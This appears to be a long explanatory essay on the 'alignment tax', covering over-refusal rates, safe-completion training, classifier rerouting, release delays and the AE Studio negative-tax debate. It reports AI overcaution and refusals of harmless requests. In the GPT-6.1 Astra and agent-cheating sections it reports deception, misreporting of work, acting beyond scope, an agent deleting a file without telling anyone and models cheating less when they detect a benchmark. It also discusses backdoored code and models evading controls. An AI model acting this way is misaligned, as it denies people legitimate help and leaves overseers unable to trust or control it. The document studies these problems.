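Identifying mistaken refusals in real conversations requires someone to read them, which is slow and raises privacy problems. Researchers usually test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and measure the share that the assistant declines. They also need to test harmful prompts, since a model could avoid over-refusal by answering everything, including harmful requests.

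Refusal rates in these tests are much higher than on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's o1 failed to answer 6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and the 7-billion-parameter model with SAVeR² safety training refused 48% of harmless requests across three such tests. The 0.05% for Claude's classifiers is lower mainly because most ordinary requests don't look dangerous. If 1% of a company's traffic were harmless requests that look harmful, refusing 6% of them would mean refusing 0.06% of all traffic, and refusing 48% would mean refusing 0.48%. The classifier figure also excludes requests that the assistant itself declines, so users may see more refusals than that.

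A test score is therefore a better guide than a traffic figure for a nurse or a security engineer, whose ordinary questions often sound alarming. For the company's average customer, the traffic figure is better. Neither measure counts answers that leave out what the user needed but aren't refusals.

### Answering as far as is safe

In 2025, OpenAI began training its models to answer as far as is safe, instead of training them to decide when to refuse. It calls the new approach safe-completion. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the earlier training using a question about the wiring needed to set off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise but refused when it was phrased more bluntly, although the information requested was the same. Training had made the model sensitive to how a request sounds, which is bad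 for safety and for harmless users who phrase things badly.

Safe-completion training teaches the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions fully, gives general guidance without operational detail on restricted topics, and declines where even that would be unsafe, explaining why and suggesting an alternative. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier rather than on whether the user is asking for advice or instructions. For example, the policy now allows a broad overview of how car thieves work.

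The reinforcement learning reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so when a full answer would be unsafe, it favours safe general guidance over a bare refusal or a fuller but borderline answer. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the guidance earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the borderline answer 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the previous section's controlled pair of models, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, although it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities. An automatic grader rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the safe-completion version scored more than a point higher on malicious prompts but only a little higher on harmless and dual-use ones.

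Much of the large gain on malicious prompts probably comes from better refusals, since the rubric gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to one with safety information and 3 to one with useful alternatives. Most of the gain isn't a reduction in over-refusal, because the model shouldn't carry out those requests anyway. On 620 prompts about biological risks, some of them harmless look-alikes, the safe-completion version was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful. That average covers the whole set, so it doesn't measure the rate of over-refusal either.

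The helpfulness scores also count only safe answers. In the fireworks example, GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, declined to give the specifications and suggested professional standards, the manufacturer's data and a checklist for suppliers. o3's full answer would have been more useful to a licensed fireworks technician. But if the grader marks that answer as unsafe, o3's helpfulness average excludes it, and the comparison doesn't count the help the technician lost with GPT-5.

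The human evaluation avoids this problem because reviewers compared the two models' answers directly, using their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%, and rated 90% of its answers safe, against 85% for o3. The controlled pair gave a similar result and is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Both comparisons suggest that much of the loss of usability from refusals came from treating every request as a choice between a full answer and none.

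GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. Among its unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took another approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic offered approved organisations the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

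At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. It acknowledged that it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. At a million sessions a day, 5% would be 50,000, a hundred times the 500 in the earlier example, though a session can contain many requests, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than no answer.

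The average hardly applied to biologists, who could pay for Fable 5 and rarely get an answer from it. Anthropic chose to launch the model with nearly all biology questions blocked rather than delay it until a more precise classifier was ready. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged requests sent through Anthropic's API, its interface for other software, were refused unless the customer had enabled the fallback. The refusals affected independent testers, among others. In the Claude Code programming tool, the fallback was automatic, but only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't check the logs could credit Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8.

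The limits on helping to develop other advanced AI models were at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made these limits visible, while warning that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers. It later made the affected requests fall back to an Opus model as well. A hidden safeguard reduces usability at least as much as a visible one, and probably more, because a user who doesn't know about it won't know to try another model or rephrase the question.

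Later updates removed many of the mistakes. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

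Fable 5.1 followed in September. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's launch materials, reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Users could now ask Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests for exploits or penetration testing still went to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, so comparing them shows the effect of the safeguards without the differences in training that complicate most measurements of an alignment tax. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a tax of 5.1 points, or between three and four tasks.

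Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the gap alone is only suggestive. But Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Those interventions were probably mistakes because, as paddo points out, none of the task areas involve cybersecurity. Anthropic also says it ran the test with earlier, less precise safeguards, so Fable 5.1's customers may lose less than five points.

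On two other tests, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened. That is fair for a customer whose request fails, but it overstates the loss for one who gets an answer from another model. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly less safely than Mythos 5.1 did alone, because the weaker fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

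Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it has expanded the programmes through which organisations in security and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Accepted organisations face fewer false refusals but have to complete paperwork, and people whom the programmes don't accept still get the weaker answers.

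### Do refusals drive customers away?

The commercial cost of these safeguards is much harder to measure. Leike noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers can easily switch between models offered through an API. His example, DALL·E 2, lost ground to image generators with fewer safeguards, but he acknowledged that this is only a correlation, and the confounders are large. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, run it on their own computer and modify it, while DALL·E 2 was available only through OpenAI, so many users might have preferred Stable Diffusion even if both had refused the same requests. A company could get a better estimate by randomly assigning users slightly different classifier thresholds, within the range it considers safe, and comparing how many in each group cancel their subscriptions.

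## Release delays and the cost of alignment work

Alignment work can also delay a model's release, which leaves customers without it in the meantime. Researchers measure this part of the alignment tax less often than any other. Anyone with an open model can compare its test scores before and after safety training, but only the developer knows how many people worked on a model's alignment and for how long. Leike's figures for InstructGPT are a rare exception, but he called his estimate of the total cost a pretty rough guess.

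### Nine months, then three

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That is well above its 1.8% share of the training compute, so most of the money presumably went on staff, contractors and software.

Leike thought that most of this cost didn't depend on the size of the model. The same software can train a small model or a large one, and contractors need about as long to compare two answers from either. If a model cost ten times as much as GPT-3 and its developer repeated the same alignment work, the share would fall to 0.5–2%. But Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning a larger model, because they have more invested in it.

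The first pipeline took OpenAI about nine months. Adding staff would have saved only some of that time, because contractors can't rank a model's answers until the model exists. Most steps also needed several attempts.

By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the code and data. Customer prompts and good human-written answers are as useful for training the next model as they were for the last. Comparisons of model answers probably go out of date sooner, because the answers come from an older model.

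Leike warned against expecting this saving to last. RLHF works when people can tell which of two answers is better, which is easy enough with short summaries. With two long proofs, or two large changes to a program, a rater may choose the one that looks better and so reward a well-hidden mistake. Leike expected developers to need AI-assisted evaluation for such work, with models helping people judge other models' answers, but the infrastructure to do this well didn't exist yet. A developer who has to replace the method of judging answers can make only limited use of old comparisons and a well-tested RLHF pipeline, so the next technique could again take many months to get working.

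### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of alignment holding up a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in OpenAI's line for its customers' hardest work. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

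Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would carry on with a task without asking permission, and at times it used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

At the same time, it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI could have sold a more capable model in October if it had accepted a less aligned one, which is the tradeoff that the term "alignment tax" describes.

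*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) and *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) give the dates of the releases before and after. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference |
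| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation, but the delay was shorter because GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't yet due. Customers would have had their upgrade 47 days earlier if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on 1 October, and 17 days earlier if it had done so on 31 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, says that stricter requirements are now slowing the company's releases. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, mentions one such requirement, an alignment evaluation that Astra had to go through before OpenAI's staff could use it more widely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier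 reinforcement-learning run.

A requirement of this kind always takes staff time, but it delays the release only if other work has to wait for it. For example, a two-week evaluation adds no delay if it runs while engineers spend three weeks preparing the servers for launch. But if OpenAI has to finish the documentation before training can continue, every extra day of paperwork may delay the release by a day.

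Outsiders can't count delays that happen before a model has a public release date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. The pause may have set back later models, which had no public release dates, by more than the cancellation set back Astra.

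### Why the delay doesn't measure the tax

If we count the 17 to 47 days as an alignment tax, we assume that a developer with no interest in alignment would have released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. That isn't certain, because the faults that made the model unsafe also made it less useful. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an older agent saves its user 60 minutes on each task and reports honestly what it did. A newer, more capable agent saves 75 minutes, but the user has to spend 20 minutes checking its report, so it saves five minutes less overall. A company that cared only about sales might also hold back such a model, and part of the delay would then be ordinary quality control.

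In the meantime, OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra and finished GPT-6.2 Astra. Riley reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its list price is also 20% lower, according to Rojas. If OpenAI moved people from the cancelled launch to GPT-6.2 Astra, customers who waited a few weeks may have got a better model sooner than they otherwise would have.

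It is just as hard to tell what the delay achieved. OpenAI told Zeff that it would concentrate on the safety of future models, so GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. Its reception was mixed. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

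Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted. He wrote that it often went beyond its task and seemed "pretty misaligned" to him. This is one critic's impression, and it is weak evidence of how the model compares with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public never used. But going beyond the task was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so the extra weeks may not have removed it.

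The lost revenue is equally hard to estimate. Leike noted that each day of delay has a commercial cost if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only what the new model would have added. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised daily revenue from $10 million to $10.5 million, to invent numbers again, a 30-day delay cost $15 million, not $315 million. OpenAI would have to subtract any damage the model would have done to customers' files and accounts, which nobody can observe either, and add whatever it spent on GPT-6.1 Astra and couldn't reuse.

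### Releasing a model to some customers first

Anthropic had released a model in stages earlier in the year to address a different risk. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, while the selected organisations hardly waited, so an average delay would describe neither group. The wait also gave the selected organisations time to fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model. OpenAI was worried about GPT-6.1 Astra's own behaviour, and a restricted release would have helped less with that, because a model that misreports its work does so even for trustworthy customers.

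A developer can shorten a release delay by accepting less precise safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with cautious classifiers instead of waiting for more precise ones, which sent more harmless requests to a weaker model. An estimate of the alignment tax that counts only release delays, or only refusals after release, can therefore miss much of it.

Governments can also cause delays. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer. A request to one company gives its rivals an advantage that a rule for everyone would not. For this reason, Leike thought that companies in a competitive market could bear large alignment taxes only if somebody enforced common standards. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks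 for such standards, including on when development should slow or stop.

### When AI systems do the alignment research

Leike's argument that AI systems doing alignment research can bear large performance taxes depends on how much the research would cost without them. Let w be that cost, as a share of the new model's development budget, and let T be the tax on the systems that do the research (10 for a tax of 1,000%). The research then costs

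w × (1 + T)

The table sets Leike's example, a 1,000% tax on research that would otherwise cost 1% of the budget, beside other values.

| Cost without the tax | 100% tax | 1,000% tax | 10,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the budget | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% of the budget | 2% | 11% | 101% |
| 10% of the budget | 20% | 110% | 1,010% |

The argument depends as much on the 1% as on the tax, and Leike offered the 1% only as an illustration. If the research would cost 10% of the budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would make it cost more than the model it is meant to align.

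In this scenario, every new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work, which the previous generation does. Leike added that this is affordable only if the tax on each generation isn't much higher than on the one before, since otherwise the taxes compound. Suppose the work still costs 1% of the budget without a tax, but the multiplier (1 + T) starts at 11 and doubles with each generation. The work then takes 11%, 22%, 44% and 88% of the budget in the first four generations, and 176% in the fifth.

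In his other scenario, researchers need to find only one solution, which then works for models of any capability. They can fund it if the total cost after tax, X, is less than Y, the most that humanity could raise in time. Leike concluded that the tax makes little difference to the outcome unless the cost before tax is very close to Y. This holds for small taxes but not for the large ones he was defending. With a 1,000% tax, X is eleven times the cost before tax, so the tax makes the solution unaffordable whenever that cost is between about 9% and 100% of Y. If Y is $100 billion, for example, the tax raises the cost of a $20 billion project to $220 billion, which is more than humanity could raise.

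Extra computation can compensate for wrong answers that somebody can recognise, but it helps much less with the deception that Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers who use an AI system to run experiments rely on its account of what it did. If the system misreports its work, repeating the experiments would give them more accounts to check.

Delay is more serious than expense because alignment research has to keep pace with capabilities. If it falls behind, Leike wrote, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would take very difficult coordination. He therefore wanted to minimise development cost and delay, and to start the work as early as possible.

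Expense and delay are partly linked, though. A 1,000% tax means eleven times as much computation. A three-week project still takes three weeks if the work can run in parallel on eleven times as many chips, but it takes 33 weeks on the original number. Experiments that depend on one another's results take longer even with spare chips.

The deadline may also move. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision on both alignment and deep learning, which produces new capabilities. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If such systems speed up both kinds of research equally, alignment does not advance relative to capabilities. If only the systems doing alignment research bear a heavy tax, alignment falls behind, and the company would have to reserve more of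 its computing power for alignment to make up the difference.

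## The AE Studio argument for a negative alignment tax, and its critics

A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to skimp on alignment work as long as it competes with capabilities work for money and computing power. In September 2024, the company AE Studio argued that the best alignment methods would remove that reason by making AI systems more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* starts from the premise that somebody will build more powerful AI, whatever alignment researchers recommend, because so much money depends on it. A method that makes systems safer but less capable will then lose out. A method with no tax is better, but a developer who doesn't care about safety has no reason to use it. If a method makes systems both safer and more capable, even that developer has to adopt it to keep up.

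In the best case, a technique would eliminate existential risk from AI and improve capabilities so clearly that nobody could compete without it. AE Studio doesn't claim to have found such a technique. It calls the idea fairly speculative and optimistic, and thinks it would be unwise to keep advancing capabilities before a robust technique of this kind exists. It also accepts that a method that moves the whole trade-off frontier outward would still leave some choices between performance and alignment.

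The essay cites AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. This is weak support for a negative tax, because both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and two goals that overlap even slightly aren't mutually exclusive. A researcher who expects a large positive tax could disagree with both statements.

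### The proposed examples

AE Studio's main example is RLHF. It points out that GPT-4 is far more useful and far better aligned than its base model, and quotes the gains Anthropic reported for its larger models in 2022. It also notes that all the leading developers use RLHF, doubts that they adopted it out of concern about existential risk, and infers that they needed it to compete.

Its second example is process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps. AE Studio called OpenAI's o1 the strongest evidence that this improves both capabilities and alignment, although OpenAI has never confirmed that it trained o1 this way.

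AE Studio was most excited about what it calls prosocial algorithms. It suspects that human brains run processes that make people take account of one another. Candidates include empathy, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and self-other overlap, in which a mind represents other people much as it represents itself. An AI system with equivalents of these would include people's interests in its own goals, which might make it both safer and better at cooperating.

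One reader objected that any agent loses something by serving goals other than its own. An agent that maximises only its own goal will always achieve it at least as well as an agent with the same options that also gives weight to other people's goals. AE Studio replied that designers should build other people's interests into the agent's goals from the start, so that it has no separate goal to sacrifice. That doesn't help a company that wants as much profit as possible, for example, because an agent that also weighs other people's interests may earn less.

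A better answer is that the two agents may not have the same options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can earn 10 by breaking an agreement or 8 by keeping it. If nobody can tell the agents apart, the selfish one earns 10, the prosocial one earns 8, and the tax is 2. If customers can tell them apart and refuse to deal with the selfish agent, it earns nothing, the prosocial one still earns 8, and the tax is −8. A negative tax from prosociality would therefore depend on whether people can recognise which systems to trust.

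A reader of the essay suggested a different idea, training models on large synthetic datasets that demonstrate good values. When *Alignment Pretraining* later tried a version of this, the models behaved better but lost a little general ability.

AE Studio has since taken the argument to policymakers and investors. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, from February 2025, compares alignment with solar and wind power, which people dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares it with the F-16, a light fighter aircraft whose design military leaders at first thought naive. In both cases a supposed constraint became an advantage, but that is little evidence that alignment will do the same. The comparison with solar power suggests that the tax would first be positive for a long time.

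### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall is a related idea based on profit instead of capability. It is an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) and to increase its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. In this scheme, an alignment tax is an investment that helps alignment but reduces profits over that period.

Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, is one proposed example of a negative alignment tax. Its assistant breaks a literature review into small steps that people can check separately, an approach called factored cognition. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so being able to check the work also makes the product more appealing to them.

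Laws and customer demand can determine whether an investment is a tax or a windfall, even if the technology stays the same. A law that requires safety testing makes it more expensive to skip the tests, and customers who worry about safety will pay more for a safe product, as Volvo found with cars. Companies can exploit only the windfalls they know about. Start-ups tend to plan a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so outside researchers could speed up adoption by finding windfalls and publishing them.

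An alignment measure can be very profitable for a company and still lower its model's performance. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to train that behaviour away, even if the finished model then refused some legitimate requests from customers.

### What the adoption of RLHF is evidence for

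RLHF usually teaches a model to follow instructions and to avoid harm, but only following instructions necessarily makes it more useful. A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* expected capabilities to improve if developers told raters to reward only helpfulness. The reader also thought that RLHF's alignment tax at each use must be positive, because people often complain about refusals.

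The same reader had proposed a method in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether a plan will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, so that part has a small positive tax, although nearly all the design work serves both checks.

AE Studio replied by distinguishing methods that developers can use to improve either alignment or capability from methods that inherently improve both. It put RLHF in the second group. It thought RLHF accounts for so much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model that counting refusals as a lack of capability is a stretch.

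This doesn't answer the objection. Anthropic used RLHF to make helpful-only models, and its crowdworkers found them more helpful than the models it had also trained to be harmless. RLHF therefore seems to be one of the methods that can serve either goal. Its universal adoption is good evidence that companies profit from models that follow instructions, but much weaker evidence that avoiding harm makes a model more capable, because companies also have their reputations and the law to consider.

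Another reader described a hypothetical positive tax. A base model would be reluctant to work, but with the right prompt it would sometimes write professional code containing a subtle, deliberate backdoor. The version trained with RLHF would reliably write novice code without one, so its users would give up skill for safety. By contrast, a base model that merely ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so almost any training that makes it follow them will improve it on both counts.

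### Other uses of the money

One reader raised the opportunity cost of alignment work, arguing that if a company knows a cheaper way to increase capabilities, alignment has a positive tax even when it improves the model. Suppose $10 million of alignment work increases a model's value by $12 million, while the same sum spent on pretraining would increase it by $15 million. The alignment work has paid for itself, but the company is $3 million worse off than if it had spent the money on pretraining.

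AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That was plausibly true of InstructGPT's fine-tuning, but the first round of such work is likely to bring the largest gains. If every $10 million spent on pretraining adds $15 million of value, while the first $10 million spent on alignment adds $40 million and the second adds $12 million, then the two rounds of alignment work add $52 million in total, compared with $30 million from pretraining. The second round still has a tax of $3 million, because pretraining would have added that much more, and a company that cares only about value will stop after the first.

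The same reader would leave methods with a negative tax out of the total. Even if 90% of alignment methods were cost-effective ways to increase capabilities, the reader would still say that the other 10% impose an alignment tax. Counting this way makes sense because gains that a developer would get anyway don't offset the tax from the remaining methods. If a safe system needs ten methods, nine of which also make it more capable, a developer with no interest in safety will use the nine and skip the tenth.

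### Misalignment that training hides

All these calculations assume that the method makes the system more aligned. One critic of the essay argued that RLHF instead makes alignment worse by covering up failures. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so a model will look well aligned to anyone who judges it by whether it takes such actions. If companies favour RLHF because it is profitable, the critic wrote, the result is a huge positive tax.

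*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one way this could happen. A powerful AI system sometimes gets around its developers' controls, and the developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch. This selects for a system that more carefully avoids misbehaviour they could plausibly detect, so what remains after each round of training is harder to find.

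AE Studio said it was empirically false that RLHF makes current models less aligned. It argued that without such techniques, anyone could ask a frontier model how to make anthrax or build bombs, and that misuse on this scale could itself be catastrophic. The critic, however, was asking how RLHF affects society as a whole. Developers can use it to train a model that removes spambots from a website or to train more convincing spambots, and the critic thought training the spambots was easier.

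A recent experiment suggests that a measured improvement can depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, so the drop doesn't prove that it conceals bad intentions. Either way, a benchmark that the model recognises could greatly understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

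AE Studio is now closer to the critic's position. It says that RLHF, refusal training and output classifiers shape a model's behaviour but "don't align the model underneath". It still expects alignment to last only if it also makes a model more capable, because a system that keeps learning after release would otherwise lose it. That may be right, but RLHF was the essay's best-documented example of a negative alignment tax, and the general claim has much less evidence if RLHF doesn't produce real alignment.

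### Three quantities called a tax

Another reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* separated three things that people might mean by the term. Writing D for the difficulty of building a transformative AI system, we can express them as

T₁ = D(nearest safe system) − D(nearest dangerous system)

T₂ = E[D | the system is safe] − E[D]

T₃ = the average capability or usefulness lost through effort spent on alignment

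T₁ compares the two systems that are technologically closest, even if nobody is likely to build either. T₂ averages over the systems people are likely to build and compares the safe ones with all of them. The reader argued that T₃ can be negative while T₁ and T₂ are positive, so calling a negative T₃ good news is too hasty.

For example, suppose difficulty is measured in years of work, and the nearest dangerous system is 5 years away and the nearest safe one 8. Among likely systems, there is an 80% chance of a dangerous one that takes 6 years and a 20% chance of a safe one that takes 9, so the expected time is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 years. Now suppose alignment research makes AI systems more useful, which gives a negative T₃, and these systems speed up all AI development, so that every project takes 10% less time.

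| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest dangerous system | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| Nearest safe system | 8 years | 7.2 years |
| T₁ | 3 years | 2.7 years |
| Expected time, any likely system | 6.6 years | 5.9 years |
| Expected time, if it is safe | 9 years | 8.1 years |
| T₂ | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |

Both gaps have shrunk a little, but the dangerous system is still easier to build and now arrives six months earlier.

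AE Studio agreed that a negative T₃ doesn't by itself make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it wasn't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. It wanted techniques powerful enough that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would choose the safe route. That amounts to hoping for a negative T₁, but the essay's evidence concerns T₃. RLHF can't show whether T₁ is positive or negative, because developers can use it in building either a safe system or a dangerous one.

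### Safety scores that rise with capability

The essay also warned against "safetywashing", which means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had investigated how easily this can happen. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and combined the results into one capability score per model:

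score of model i = Σ_j B_ij v_j

B_ij is model i's result on benchmark j, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The weights v_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The resulting single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

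| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
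| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

The MT-Bench result applies directly to AE Studio's main example. If alignment means giving answers that people prefer, then making a model smarter also makes it more aligned, and a negative tax is close to true by definition. The result for hazardous knowledge shows that other kinds of safety get worse as models improve.

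Even the choice of formula can create a link with capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, combines two things:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer and a(c) is the share of answers with that confidence that are correct. The first term is the calibration error, and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first term.

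These correlations describe a particular set of models, most of which are now far behind the frontier. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary written by the study's authors, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety work, which could produce a correlation by itself. A co-author agreed that the correlations aren't causal, and described them as a practical first step towards predicting which safety problems will persist in larger models.

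A high correlation could even be a sign of success. The summary describes the ideal as finding training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, which is close to what AE Studio wants. One author expected RLHF to tie truthfulness and reduced toxicity to capability, but the difference between base and chat models was smaller and less consistent than expected.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

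Current models allow a rough check on whether more capable systems are also better behaved. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the beginning of December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

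| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
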